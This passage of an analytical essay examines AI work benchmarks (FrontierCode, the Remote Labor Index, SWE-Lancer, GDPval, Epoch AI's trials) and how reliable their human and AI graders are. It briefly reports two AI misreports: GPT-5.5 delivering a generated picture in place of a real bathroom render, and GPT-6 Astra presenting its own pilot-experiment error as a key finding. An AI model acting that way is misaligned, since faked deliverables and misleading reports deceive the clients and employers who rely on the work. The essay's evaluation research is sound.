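Many of the new criteria test what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, a task description might mention a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a parallel part, and the agent has to find and fix both. Good engineers do this, and maintainers are right to value it.

But OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified counted tests for undescribed behaviour, as in the SymPy task, as faults. Cognition's defence is that a competent contributor could work out the missing requirement from the instructions and the existing code. The distinction is reasonable, but someone has to decide in each case what a competent contributor could work out, and the person who wrote the task already knows the answer.

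Thoroughness can also conflict with scope. An agent that fixes the parallel bug may change files the maintainer wanted left alone, and one that keeps to the description may leave the bug in place. A human contributor who was unsure would ask. An agent in FrontierCode has to work alone, so a wrong guess about what the maintainer wanted can reduce its score to zero.

### A stricter standard than merging

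Lu and colleagues say the central question is whether the maintainer would merge the PR. Yet in 60% of version 1.0 tasks and 80% of version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the PR that the project merged. Cognition says its audits often found subtle problems in the merged code. In one case, an automated audit found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the maintainers after a human confirmed it.

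Merging a vulnerability like this is a false acceptance, and a benchmark shouldn't reproduce it. But correcting such errors moves the standard away from what maintainers do in practice. With more than 40 hours per task, a maintainer can think of requirements that would never come up in an ordinary review. Some merged PRs might fail the benchmark's blockers. Lu and colleagues don't report scores for merged PRs or for new work by human contributors.

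The scores are hard to interpret without a human baseline. METR's study needed one because its maintainers also rejected many human patches. A model's 50% on FrontierCode's Main subset would be impressive if experienced contributors scored 60%, but not if they scored 95%.

### The 81% claim

Lu and colleagues give one figure for the grader's accuracy but describe it in two ways. They first say that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. Later they say that it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks. The second claim is broader, because misclassifications include false rejections as well as false positives, which are false acceptances.

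The announcement doesn't make clear whether the 81% reduction applies only to false acceptances or to all errors. If a benchmark made 10 false acceptances and 10 false rejections in every 100 verdicts, cutting only the false acceptances by 81% would leave about 12 errors, a 40% reduction in total errors. Cutting all errors by 81% would leave about four.

Lu and colleagues also don't explain how they established which solutions were truly correct, saying only that they analysed records of agents' attempts. A month later, OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro to be broken, which makes it an easy benchmark to beat on this measure.

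The larger problem is that both claims concern correctness. Lu and colleagues define a false positive as rewarding a wrong solution and a false negative as penalising a correct one. In the LOG_WARNING task, Opus 4.8's patch behaves correctly and still fails, as the maintainer intended. Counting wrong and correct solutions accurately can't show whether the patch should have failed, so the 81% figure doesn't test the main claim that the benchmark measures what maintainers would merge.

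### Cognition's interest in the results

Cognition sells a coding agent and trains its own models, so it benefits when they score well on its benchmark. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) promoted the company's new model with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, less than a percentage point behind Claude Fable 5.1 and at 64% lower cost. With 100 tasks, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

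Six weeks later, Cognition published the version 2.0 results, in which its own model, SWE-2, fell from third to sixth among the eight models in the table. That drop makes it unlikely that Cognition was shaping the benchmark to favor its product.

The scores give little evidence that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to version 1.1, though the drop raises that suspicion. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, and SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0. If the extra training had mainly taught the model the old benchmark's peculiarities, the lead should have shrunk on the new tasks.

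A more lasting concern is that Cognition controls the evidence. It keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers in training, but this also prevents outsiders from auditing the rubrics as OpenAI audited SWE-bench. Cognition does let other AI developers have their models evaluated. Epoch AI lists the version 1.1 scores on its site but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so they aren't an independent replication.

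### Whether a fresh maintainer would agree

No one appears to have published a test of whether a maintainer who hasn't seen a rubric agrees with its verdicts. Cognition could do this fairly simply by showing a second maintainer of the same project a sample of passing and failing patches, without their scores, and asking whether to merge each one.

The second maintainer would sometimes disagree with the rubric because maintainers disagree with each other. The study would therefore need two maintainers per project who had not helped write the rubric. If they agreed with the rubric about as often as with each other, the grader would be a good substitute for a maintainer of that project. If they agreed with each other much more often, the rubric would reflect its author's personal preferences.

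The most useful patches to include would be ones that failed only one blocker, on a design point, like the LOG_WARNING patch. If fresh maintainers accepted most of them, Cognition could turn those blockers into non-blockers, and the models' scores would rise without any change in their code.

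## The Remote Labor Index: evaluators standing in for a client

FrontierCode depends on maintainers writing down what they would accept. A client who orders a logo or an animated advertisement often can't specify this, and no test suite can check whether the result looks professional. In the Remote Labor Index (RLI), people instead look at each piece of work and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, released the RLI in October 2025 with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

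### The 240 projects

Most of the projects come from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 of these freelancers and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They added about 30 projects by people they found elsewhere online. After several rounds of review, they had 240 projects.

Each project consists of a written brief, the files the professional started from, and the work the professional delivered. One brief is for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another is for a browser game in which players merge falling objects. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and about $633, because a few projects were very large.

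Clients had paid for most of this work, so a real client had usually decided to accept the human version, just as maintainers had decided to merge the patches in SWE-bench. No client made that decision about the AI version.

Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and work that takes a long time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out content writing, because AI systems could already do much of it. A score of 40% on the Remote Labor Index therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 40% of freelance work. Including content writing would probably raise the score, and including tutoring or project management might lower it.

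The agents' instructions also forbid questions, so an agent has to guess when the brief is ambiguous. A freelancer could message the client, or show a draft and revise it.

### How the evaluators decide

An evaluator reads the brief, looks at the professional's work and then examines the AI's. A web-based viewer displays dozens of file types, including video, 3D models and architectural drawings. The evaluator chooses one of three ratings and explains the choice in writing:

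1. The AI's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is of significantly lower quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. The AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The same as 2, and the AI's work is also better overall.

Three evaluators judge each piece independently, and the majority decides. (An appendix note gives the number as two or three, presumably because a third vote can't change the result once two evaluators agree.) The share of projects rated 2 or 3 is the automation rate, the benchmark's main score.

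The evaluators are trained workers and subject experts. In training, they are told to judge the work as a reasonable client would, rather than by their own taste, and to overlook any minor flaw in the AI's work that the professional's work also has. They may spend up to 20 minutes on each judgment but should stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable. In the 2025 study they took 11.4 minutes on average. At that rate, three judgments on each of 240 projects take about 137 hours per AI system.

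Many of the early failures were easy to spot. Agents delivered an 8-second video when the brief asked for 8 minutes, or a set of pictures in which the same house looked different from one view to the next. Across roughly 400 evaluations, 17.6% of the AI deliverables had corrupted files, 35.7% were incomplete and 45.6% were of poor quality. Some had more than one of these problems. One of the successes was a pair of Halloween advertisements for a recipe company's sale, which required little more than generating images and including the correct discount code.

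### Why the authors dropped detailed rubrics

Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring each project against a detailed rubric. They found that work could satisfy the individual items and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

The ring project is an example. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 could produce a much better ring than earlier models had, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* calls the result unprofessional because the prongs that hold the stone are crude and rounded. A checklist drawn from the brief would cover the shape of the stone, the 3D file and the pictures in rose and yellow gold. Its writer would probably not think to add a requirement about how well the prongs are made until they had seen a ring with crude ones.

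A longer rubric might catch that fault, but the next ring would have a different one. FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours on each task to anticipate such faults, and it had the advantage that software projects already have written conventions. An overall judgment is also faster, because the evaluator can go straight to the worst problem.

The disadvantage is that the evaluators' standard isn't written down. An outsider can read a rubric and object to an item, as one could with the LOG_WARNING blocker, but to work out RLI's standard they would have to read the evaluators' explanations one by one. New evaluators may also apply a different standard without anyone noticing.

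### Two standards in one scale

The three-point scale combines two questions that can have different answers, whether a client would accept the work and whether it is as good as the professional's. Suppose a professional delivers an excellent logo and an agent delivers a decent one. A client who saw only the agent's logo might well accept it, but it doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's does. It therefore fits neither rating 1 nor rating 2 properly, and an evaluator who takes the comparison seriously will fail it.

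Price widens the difference between evaluators' judgments and real clients' decisions. Clients often accept weaker work if it is cheap enough, and in 2025 the AI deliverables cost an average of $2.34 each to produce. The scale doesn't account for clients who would take a worse logo to save $200, so the automation rate understates how much AI work such clients would accept.

It may also be too high, because the evaluator spends a few minutes on work they have no use for, while the client has to use it. A builder working from a floor plan will discover that a wall is 20 centimetres too short, but someone comparing two floor plans on a screen may not. Mazeika and colleagues don't report asking any of the original clients what they thought of the AI's version, so the size of either error is unknown.

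The evaluators also know which version is the AI's, since the professional's work is always the reference. Their training lists common faults of AI-generated work, which helps them find real problems but may also make them harsher. Like FrontierCode, RLI lacks a human baseline, which here would be a second freelancer's attempt at the same project. Two equally good freelancers won't always match each other, so even a fully human-level agent would probably score below 100%.

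### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Most were small, and together they were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991.

| Published | AI system | Automation rate | Known set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Manus's own agent |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Claude Cowork |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Codex, $50 per project |
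| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Claude Code, $50 per project |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Claude Code, $150 per project |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Not given with the score |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Not given with the score |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Not given with the score |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | "High" reasoning effort |

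Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1%, which Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reported on July 6. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* adds that this covered only 218 of the 240 projects. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 新智元, says that US export controls had interrupted the run. It also gives a score of 14.6% if all 22 missing projects are counted as failures. The later figure of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes out of 240. If the earlier verdicts stood, Fable 5 had passed 35 of the first 218 projects and three of the last 22.

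The last four scores come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It announced Fable 5.2 on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). All four scores are in the results table on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

The rise is too large for chance to explain. The *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard run by Scale AI's research arm, Scale Labs, gives no confidence intervals, but treating the projects as a random sample gives 95% intervals of roughly 1% to 5% for Manus, 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and 35% to 48% for Fable 5.2.

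The set-up changed, however. In 2025 no agent spent more than $30 on a project, and those using Scale AI's computer-use set-up had an hour by default. In July 2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop computer with over 30 professional programs and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. The Center for AI Safety also added a second AI agent as a critic, which opens the finished files, compares them with the brief as a demanding client would, and sends the work back until it approves them or the budget runs out. The Center found that the critic improved the results.

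So the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects better models together with more money, more time, better software and a round of criticism. Scores for the older models under the new conditions would have separated these causes, but the Center didn't publish them. The July comparison is also slightly uneven, because Fable 5 had three times the budget of the other two models. The Center set the higher limit because Fable 5 costs more to run and would otherwise have hit the cap on too many projects. An agent that used the full $150 would cost nearly as much as the freelancer on the median project.

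Readers of the leaderboard could easily miss all this, because in July 2026 it ranked the old and new scores in a single list and still described only the original set-up with its $30 limit.

The judging changed less, as far as outsiders can tell. Scale AI ran the human evaluations for the Center in July, and its staff had also worked on the 2025 study, although the individual evaluators may have changed. Anthropic's table of the November scores doesn't list the judges or the budget, or show whether there was a critic. For methods, it refers readers to the model's system card (a technical report on its testing). The rise from 15.8% to 41.3% could therefore partly reflect another change in conditions.

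It is safer to compare two models within Anthropic's table, where Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. If Anthropic tested both in the same way, the newer model more than doubled its predecessor's score. Fable 5.2 was not run at its highest reasoning setting, while the other models' scores in the table are at theirs.

The time horizon, which METR uses to summarize AI performance on coding, doesn't work for RLI. It relies on tasks that take people longer being harder for AI, but on RLI the success rate stays flat or rises slightly as the human's working time increases. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

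### What 94.4% agreement means

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, which they describe as high reliability. But in 2025 the evaluators rejected nearly all the AI work, so most of that agreement could have come from chance.

Kappa corrects for this. If each evaluator accepts a share p of the work, two evaluators would disagree by chance on 2p(1 − p) of it, so 94.4% agreement gives:

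kappa = 1 − 0.056 / (2p(1 − p))

The result depends heavily on p. The last column below gives the same information more concretely, as the probability that a second evaluator accepts work that the first one accepted.

| Share each evaluator accepts (p) | Kappa | Second evaluator also accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | about 0 | 3% |
| 4% | 0.27 | 30% |
| 5% | 0.41 | 44% |
| 10% | 0.69 | 72% |

Mazeika and colleagues don't report p, but their other figures give a range for it. Pairs of evaluators disagreed 5.6% of the time. When three evaluators split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the evaluators must have split on 8.4% of the work. The majority accepted about 1.75% of the work, averaged across the six AI systems. If all of those acceptances were two-to-one votes, p was about 3.4%, and if all were unanimous, it was about 4.6%.

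Kappa was then between 0.14 and 0.36, and a second evaluator would have accepted only between a sixth and two-fifths of what the first accepted. This calculation assumes that the 94.4% refers to pairs of evaluators and that the authors' later audit overturned few acceptances. If 94.4% is instead how often all three evaluators agreed, kappa is between about 0.2 and 0.5.

A separate part of the study supports the same conclusion. Evaluators compared pairs of AI deliverables and said which was better or whether they were equal. They agreed 56.9% of the time. The Remote Labor Index puts chance agreement at 33%, which gives a kappa of 0.36. One evaluator preferred the first deliverable and another the second only 5.9% of the time, so most disagreements were about whether either deliverable was better.

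The low kappa barely weakens the main finding of 2025, that agents failed at almost everything, because any evaluator would reject an empty file or a truncated video. But the low kappa does mean that the evaluators' few acceptances were unreliable, and the scores are based entirely on those acceptances.

Agreement between evaluators matters more now. At Fable 5.2's acceptance rate, 94.4% agreement would be excellent, with a kappa of about 0.88. But Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work improved and its faults became harder to find. They suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. The Center for AI Safety's July update doesn't include a new agreement figure.

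### The authors' audits

To guard against unreliable acceptances, Mazeika and colleagues checked by hand every case in which evaluators had rated the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. They could do this because there were so few cases. They don't say how many verdicts they changed. The same check on Fable 5.2's results would cover about 99 accepted projects, and the July update doesn't mention an audit of the newer models.

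To check for the opposite error, two of the authors re-judged the AI's work on 50 randomly chosen projects. They found no case in which the evaluators had wrongly preferred the human version, so they calculate that the false negative rate is at most 5.8%, with 95% confidence.

That limit is more than twice the best score at the time. If evaluators had wrongly rejected 5.8% of the work they turned down, Manus's true success rate would have been about 8% instead of 2.5%. The check also can't measure how often evaluators reject good work, because at a success rate of around 2%, a sample of 50 would contain only about one good deliverable.

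The Remote Labor Index reviewed all the acceptances but only a small sample of the rejections, so its corrections could lower the scores much more easily than raise them. This is sensible when scores are near zero, because a handful of false acceptances could double a model's result.

### An AI judge in place of the evaluators

Human judging becomes expensive when new models appear every few weeks, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it by building an AI judge from a frontier model. The judge opens both versions in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center calibrated the judge on four older systems (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max). Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of these systems' work, and the Center adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about the same share.

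It then applied the judge, with the same threshold, to two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 |

Other reasonable thresholds gave similar results. The judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 15. People therefore rejected at least about 28 of the projects the judge accepted, and possibly more, because the judge may have rejected some of the 15 that people accepted.

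The calibration matched only the total number of accepted projects, and a judge can accept the right number without picking the right ones. The judge accepted about 3% of all work from the older systems, so it can't have accepted much more than 3% of the work that people had rejected. For the two newer models, it accepted at least 11% of the rejected work.

An error rate measured on older models therefore can't be used to correct the scores of newer ones, at least with this judge. AI judges were also more lenient with failed SWE-bench patches from stronger agents. In both cases, the newer work had probably become more convincing before it was correct.

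The Center's explanation is that judging this kind of work takes the same skills as doing it, above all the ability to operate professional software. In its example, an architecture project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Designers normally produce such pictures, called renders, from a 3D model of the room, so that the pictures match its dimensions and fittings. GPT-5.5 built a misshapen 3D model with no surface materials. Instead of rendering it, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and delivered that.

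The picture alone looks like good work, but a client who asked for a wider shower would find that the design in the picture doesn't exist. A judge has to open the 3D file and compare its geometry with the picture to detect the fake. The Center argues that an AI judge that can't reliably use the software won't do this. That is plausible, but the Center doesn't report how many of the judge's errors were of this kind or whether the judge accepted this project. A threshold tuned on very poor work might also be too low for mediocre work.

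The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). The order was easier to get right because the experiment involved only a handful of models and the two new ones were well ahead of the rest. The Center concludes that an AI judge can track relative progress but can't replace people for measuring how much work AI can do. It notes that OpenAI reached a similar view of the automated grader for its GDPval benchmark.

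A judge that overrates newer models will also exaggerate progress over time. The acceptance rate rose about 2.5-fold, from 3.3% for the older systems to 8.33% for Opus 4.8, when human evaluators judged the work, and about sixfold when the AI judge did.

### SWE-Lancer: real managers' choices as the answer key

SWE-Lancer (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses Upwork jobs, but involves the people who originally paid for the work. It has more than 1,400 software tasks, worth $1 million in total. Some are engineering tasks, in which the model writes code and automated tests score it, much as in SWE-bench. The rest are management tasks, in which the model reads several freelancers' proposals for solving a problem and succeeds if it picks the same one as the manager hired for the job.

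These managers made live decisions with money at stake, which RLI's evaluators never do. But in the management tasks, the model judges work instead of submitting it, and its score measures how well it predicts a human manager's decisions. The tasks are therefore closer to a test of an AI judge than of an AI freelancer.

A manager's choice is an imperfect answer key. Two proposals may both be sound, but a model that picks the one the manager rejected gets no credit. The manager may also have preferred a freelancer who had done good work before, or taken the first adequate proposal to save time. Nobody tested whether the rejected proposals would have worked. A second manager would therefore sometimes choose differently, so a model's score should be compared with how often two managers agree, as well as with the score from picking at random.

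RLI couldn't use this method to test its human or AI judges. SWE-Lancer has both the proposals that managers chose and the ones they didn't choose. RLI has only one human version of each project, usually the one the client paid for, and no record of work that a client sent back.

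## GDPval and Epoch AI: professionals and an employer judge finished work

The Remote Labor Index's evaluators know which version of a project came from the AI. In GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in September 2025, professionals compare unlabeled work from the AI and a human and say which is better. Epoch AI has tried judging AI work by the standards it sets for its own staff.

### Where GDPval's tasks come from

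*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, the researchers picked the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. To identify computer-based occupations, they had a language model label each occupation's tasks as digital or not, using task lists from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

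People from those occupations wrote the tasks based on their own work. They had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than a tenth of applicants. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced, such as a revenue forecast or a legal document. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results cover a subset of 220, five for each occupation. Half of these would take a professional at least five hours.

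GDPval's tasks are more self-contained and more clearly specified than most office work. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on extensive unwritten knowledge. Experts rated 89% of the requests as well specified. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a number in the files.

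### How the experts compared the work

A grader from the relevant occupation read the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables and explained the ranking. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. Each occupation has only five tasks, so the results for a single occupation are much less reliable than the overall results.

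The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised these habits could tell which deliverable came from an AI.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. The model is slightly further from parity than that figure suggests, because every tie is counted in its favour. If two equally good workers tied 10% of the time, each would win or tie 55% of comparisons.

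For OpenAI's models, the paper's cost analysis gives win rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. A win there means graders rated the model's work better than the human version, so these figures may not be directly comparable with Claude's 47.6%. All five figures come from human graders and describe models from 2025 or earlier.

According to the graders' explanations, Claude, Gemini and Grok lost these comparisons most often because they hadn't followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to provide promised files or use the data they had been given. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude did especially well on layout and appearance.

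Some of GPT-5's formatting faults were easy to fix. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, which disappeared when it was prompted to convert its files to images and inspect them. With this prompt, its win rate rose by five percentage points.

### What 71% and 66% agreement mean

OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. Pairs of experts agreed 70.8% of the time, and the automated grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time. If one grader prefers the AI's version and another calls it a tie, that counts as half an agreement.

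Patwardhan and colleagues don't correct for chance, arguing that kappa and similar statistics are less suited to a scale with ties. But weighted kappa gives partial credit on this kind of scale. The table shows an approximate value for it, ignoring ties.

| How often graders prefer the AI's version | Chance agreement | Kappa, two experts | Kappa, automated grader and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 50% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
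| A third of the time | 56% | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The experts' 71% agreement is therefore modest. The automated grader's agreement is close to that, at 66%. After subtracting the agreement expected by chance, however, the grader's figure is only two-thirds to three-quarters of the experts'.

The automated grader also agreed less with experts when it assessed OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that language models favour their own output. Lower agreement alone doesn't show whether the grader rated these models too high or too low, but a grader that is less accurate for one company's models is a poor way to compare companies.

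Newer models may cause further problems for GDPval's automated grader, as they did for the Remote Labor Index's AI judge. OpenAI made the grader public but still recommends human experts, so anyone quoting a GDPval score should check whether it came from the grader or from experts.

### Why preferring a document differs from accepting it

A GDPval grader chooses between two documents, whereas a gatekeeper decides whether to use a single document. The invented example below has ten tasks, each with one document written by an AI and one by a professional.

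| Tasks | AI's document | Professional's document | Grader prefers | Would a gatekeeper accept the AI's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Usable | Usable | AI's | Yes |
| 3–6 | Usable | Usable | Professional's | Yes |
| 7–8 | Unusable | Unusable | AI's | No |
| 9–10 | Unusable | Usable | Professional's | No |

The AI wins four of the ten comparisons, but a gatekeeper would accept six of its documents. Only tasks 1 and 2 are successes by both measures. The AI also wins tasks 7 and 8, though its documents are unusable. A gatekeeper would accept its documents for tasks 3 to 6, where it loses the comparison.

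Either rate can also change without the other. If the AI improved its documents for tasks 9 and 10 until they were just usable, its acceptance rate would rise to 80% and its win rate would stay at 40%. If better professionals did the human work, the AI might lose all ten comparisons even though the same number of its documents were usable. GDPval's professionals were highly selected, so an employer whose alternative is an average employee might be easier to satisfy.

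Patwardhan and colleagues collected some evidence on this themselves. They took deliverables by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version and asked other experts how bad they were:

- About 48% of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", meaning that the work could be used but the human's was stronger.
- About 26% were "bad", or unfit for use.
- About 3% were "catastrophic", such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer.
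- In about 23%, the new expert disagreed with the first grader and thought the AI's version was better.

Most of the losing work was therefore usable. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so the bad and catastrophic ratings correspond to no more than 18% of all its work. If everything else was usable, its acceptance rate would have been about 82%, more than twice its win rate. Counting the disputed 23% of losses as unusable lowers the estimate to about 68%. Both figures may be too high, because nobody checked whether the winning deliverables were usable.

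The difference matters for OpenAI's estimate of how much time AI can save. In one scenario, an expert has the model try a task once, reviews the result and redoes the task by hand if it isn't good enough. OpenAI uses the win rate as the probability that it is good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human's time

On average, GPT-5 takes about 4 minutes per task, the expert's review takes about 109, and a human doing the task takes about 404. With a win rate of 39%, the total is 360 minutes, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast as without AI. But an expert who only needs usable work would redo fewer tasks. With an acceptance rate between 68% and 82%, the same formula has the expert working 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast.

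That calculation treats every rejected deliverable alike and assumes the expert catches all the bad ones. The 3% of losing deliverables rated catastrophic would be close to 2% of GPT-5's work overall. If an expert missed one, the damage could outweigh the time saved on many other tasks, and OpenAI's analysis leaves out this damage.

### The O\*NET study: a minimum standard

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech have measured acceptability directly and on a much larger scale. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), they collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI work from people with experience in the relevant jobs. The July 2026 version covers more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O\*NET, with an average of about ten evaluations each.

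The standard is "minimally sufficient quality", a lower bar than matching an expert. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The later figure is similar to the acceptance rate implied by GDPval's follow-up ratings, although the two studies used different tasks and models.

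Mertens and colleagues asked whether AI progress comes as "crashing waves", sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks, or as a "rising tide", steady improvement on many tasks at once. They found mostly a rising tide. They project that, if recent trends continue, success rates on most text-based tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030.

These rates cover a part of the economy that favours language models, because the researchers considered the tasks suitable for one. A minimum standard also suits some jobs better than others. A barely sufficient meeting summary may do no harm, but few employers would publish a research report of that quality under their own name.

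### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI holds the work it publishes to a higher standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), released on November 17, 2026, reports a test of six models on tasks from Epoch's own operations. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index that month, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

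A model can lead the index and still fail the test, because the index only ranks models, and no score on it means that a model's work is good enough to use.

The project grew out of a smaller attempt by Epoch researcher Anson Ho. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes choosing tasks that people do regularly, testing how well AI does them, and repeating the test to track progress. The AI agents failed all of Ho's tasks, but he predicted this would change by the end of the decade.

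Epoch expanded the idea in a first round, published on October 8, which tested earlier models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models received about as much context as a new employee would, and had its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

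Epoch graded the results by hand and "by our own standards", according to the lead researcher's staff page, Epoch AI's *Kelly Hong*. Each task had a rubric of items that Epoch would also use to assess a human employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. The published summaries don't mention hiding the models' names from the graders, and the graders must have known they were assessing AI work.

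*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with an average of 65%. These scores can't be used to estimate those of the November models. On the Remote Labor Index, for example, Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1.

The models did best on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worst where the task called for judgment. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's charts and still made a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple, clear one.

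### Why 65% of the rubric can mean no accepted work

Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of these results if an employee had submitted them, so the leading models had an acceptance rate of zero even though they met about two-thirds of the requirements.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a rubric has 20 items, a model's chance of meeting each one is the same, and the items are independent of each other:

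| Chance of meeting each item | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real items aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands a task will miss several at once. But the pattern probably still holds, so acceptance can stay near zero through years of progress and then climb quickly. This is compatible with the rising tide that Mertens and colleagues found. Any one task may become automatable quite suddenly, but tasks reach that point at different times, so an average over thousands of them rises smoothly.

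One of Epoch's tasks has already reached that point. Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped the task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. This is the only decision in the study about whether to use AI in live work.

Dropping the task also affects the result. If it had stayed with the other 11, Fable 5.1 would probably have succeeded on one task in 12. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, only tasks that AI can't do remain, so evaluators could keep reporting for years that no model met the standard while AI took over more of the work.

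"Rejected or sent back" also combines two different outcomes. As in METR's second study, the models couldn't revise their work after comments. Hong and colleagues don't give a score for a new employee limited to one attempt and no questions, so it's unclear how much of the missing 35% is due to the test conditions.

### What an employer can and can't judge

An employer knows what the work is for. A pilot experiment is meant to find flaws in the set-up before the real experiment begins, so an Epoch researcher would see that a report that presents such a flaw as a discovery has failed at its main purpose. A GDPval grader who saw only the finished report might find it well written and the discovery interesting.

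An employer also bears the consequences of its decisions. If Epoch accepts a faulty analysis, it will have to correct the published version, and its reputation may suffer. If it is too strict, it keeps paying people for work that AI could do. Epoch was grading the work for a study, so the test scores didn't directly lead to either consequence. But it had reason to apply its usual standards, and it acted on the result for the chart task.

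However, the October test covered only one organisation and 11 tasks, about two in each area. Even if these were a random sample of Epoch's work, a model that failed all 11 could still have a true acceptance rate of up to about 24%. Epoch also specialises in AI research, so its results may not apply to an insurance office or a hospital. Its staff were grading work that might one day replace their own, which could make them harsher, although they would also benefit from handing over routine tasks.

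House style is harder to assess. Another organisation might have published Fable 5.1's cluttered chart, so the rejection partly reflects Epoch's taste. But the model had seen many examples of what Epoch wanted, and most office jobs require working out an employer's preferences from examples.

Similar tests by other employers would help show which of AI's weaknesses are general and which are specific to one employer's work. Their percentage scores wouldn't be comparable, because 65% on a short, easy rubric means something different from 65% on a long, demanding one. The share of tasks each employer would hand over to AI would be easier to compare, as long as the count still included tasks AI had already taken over.

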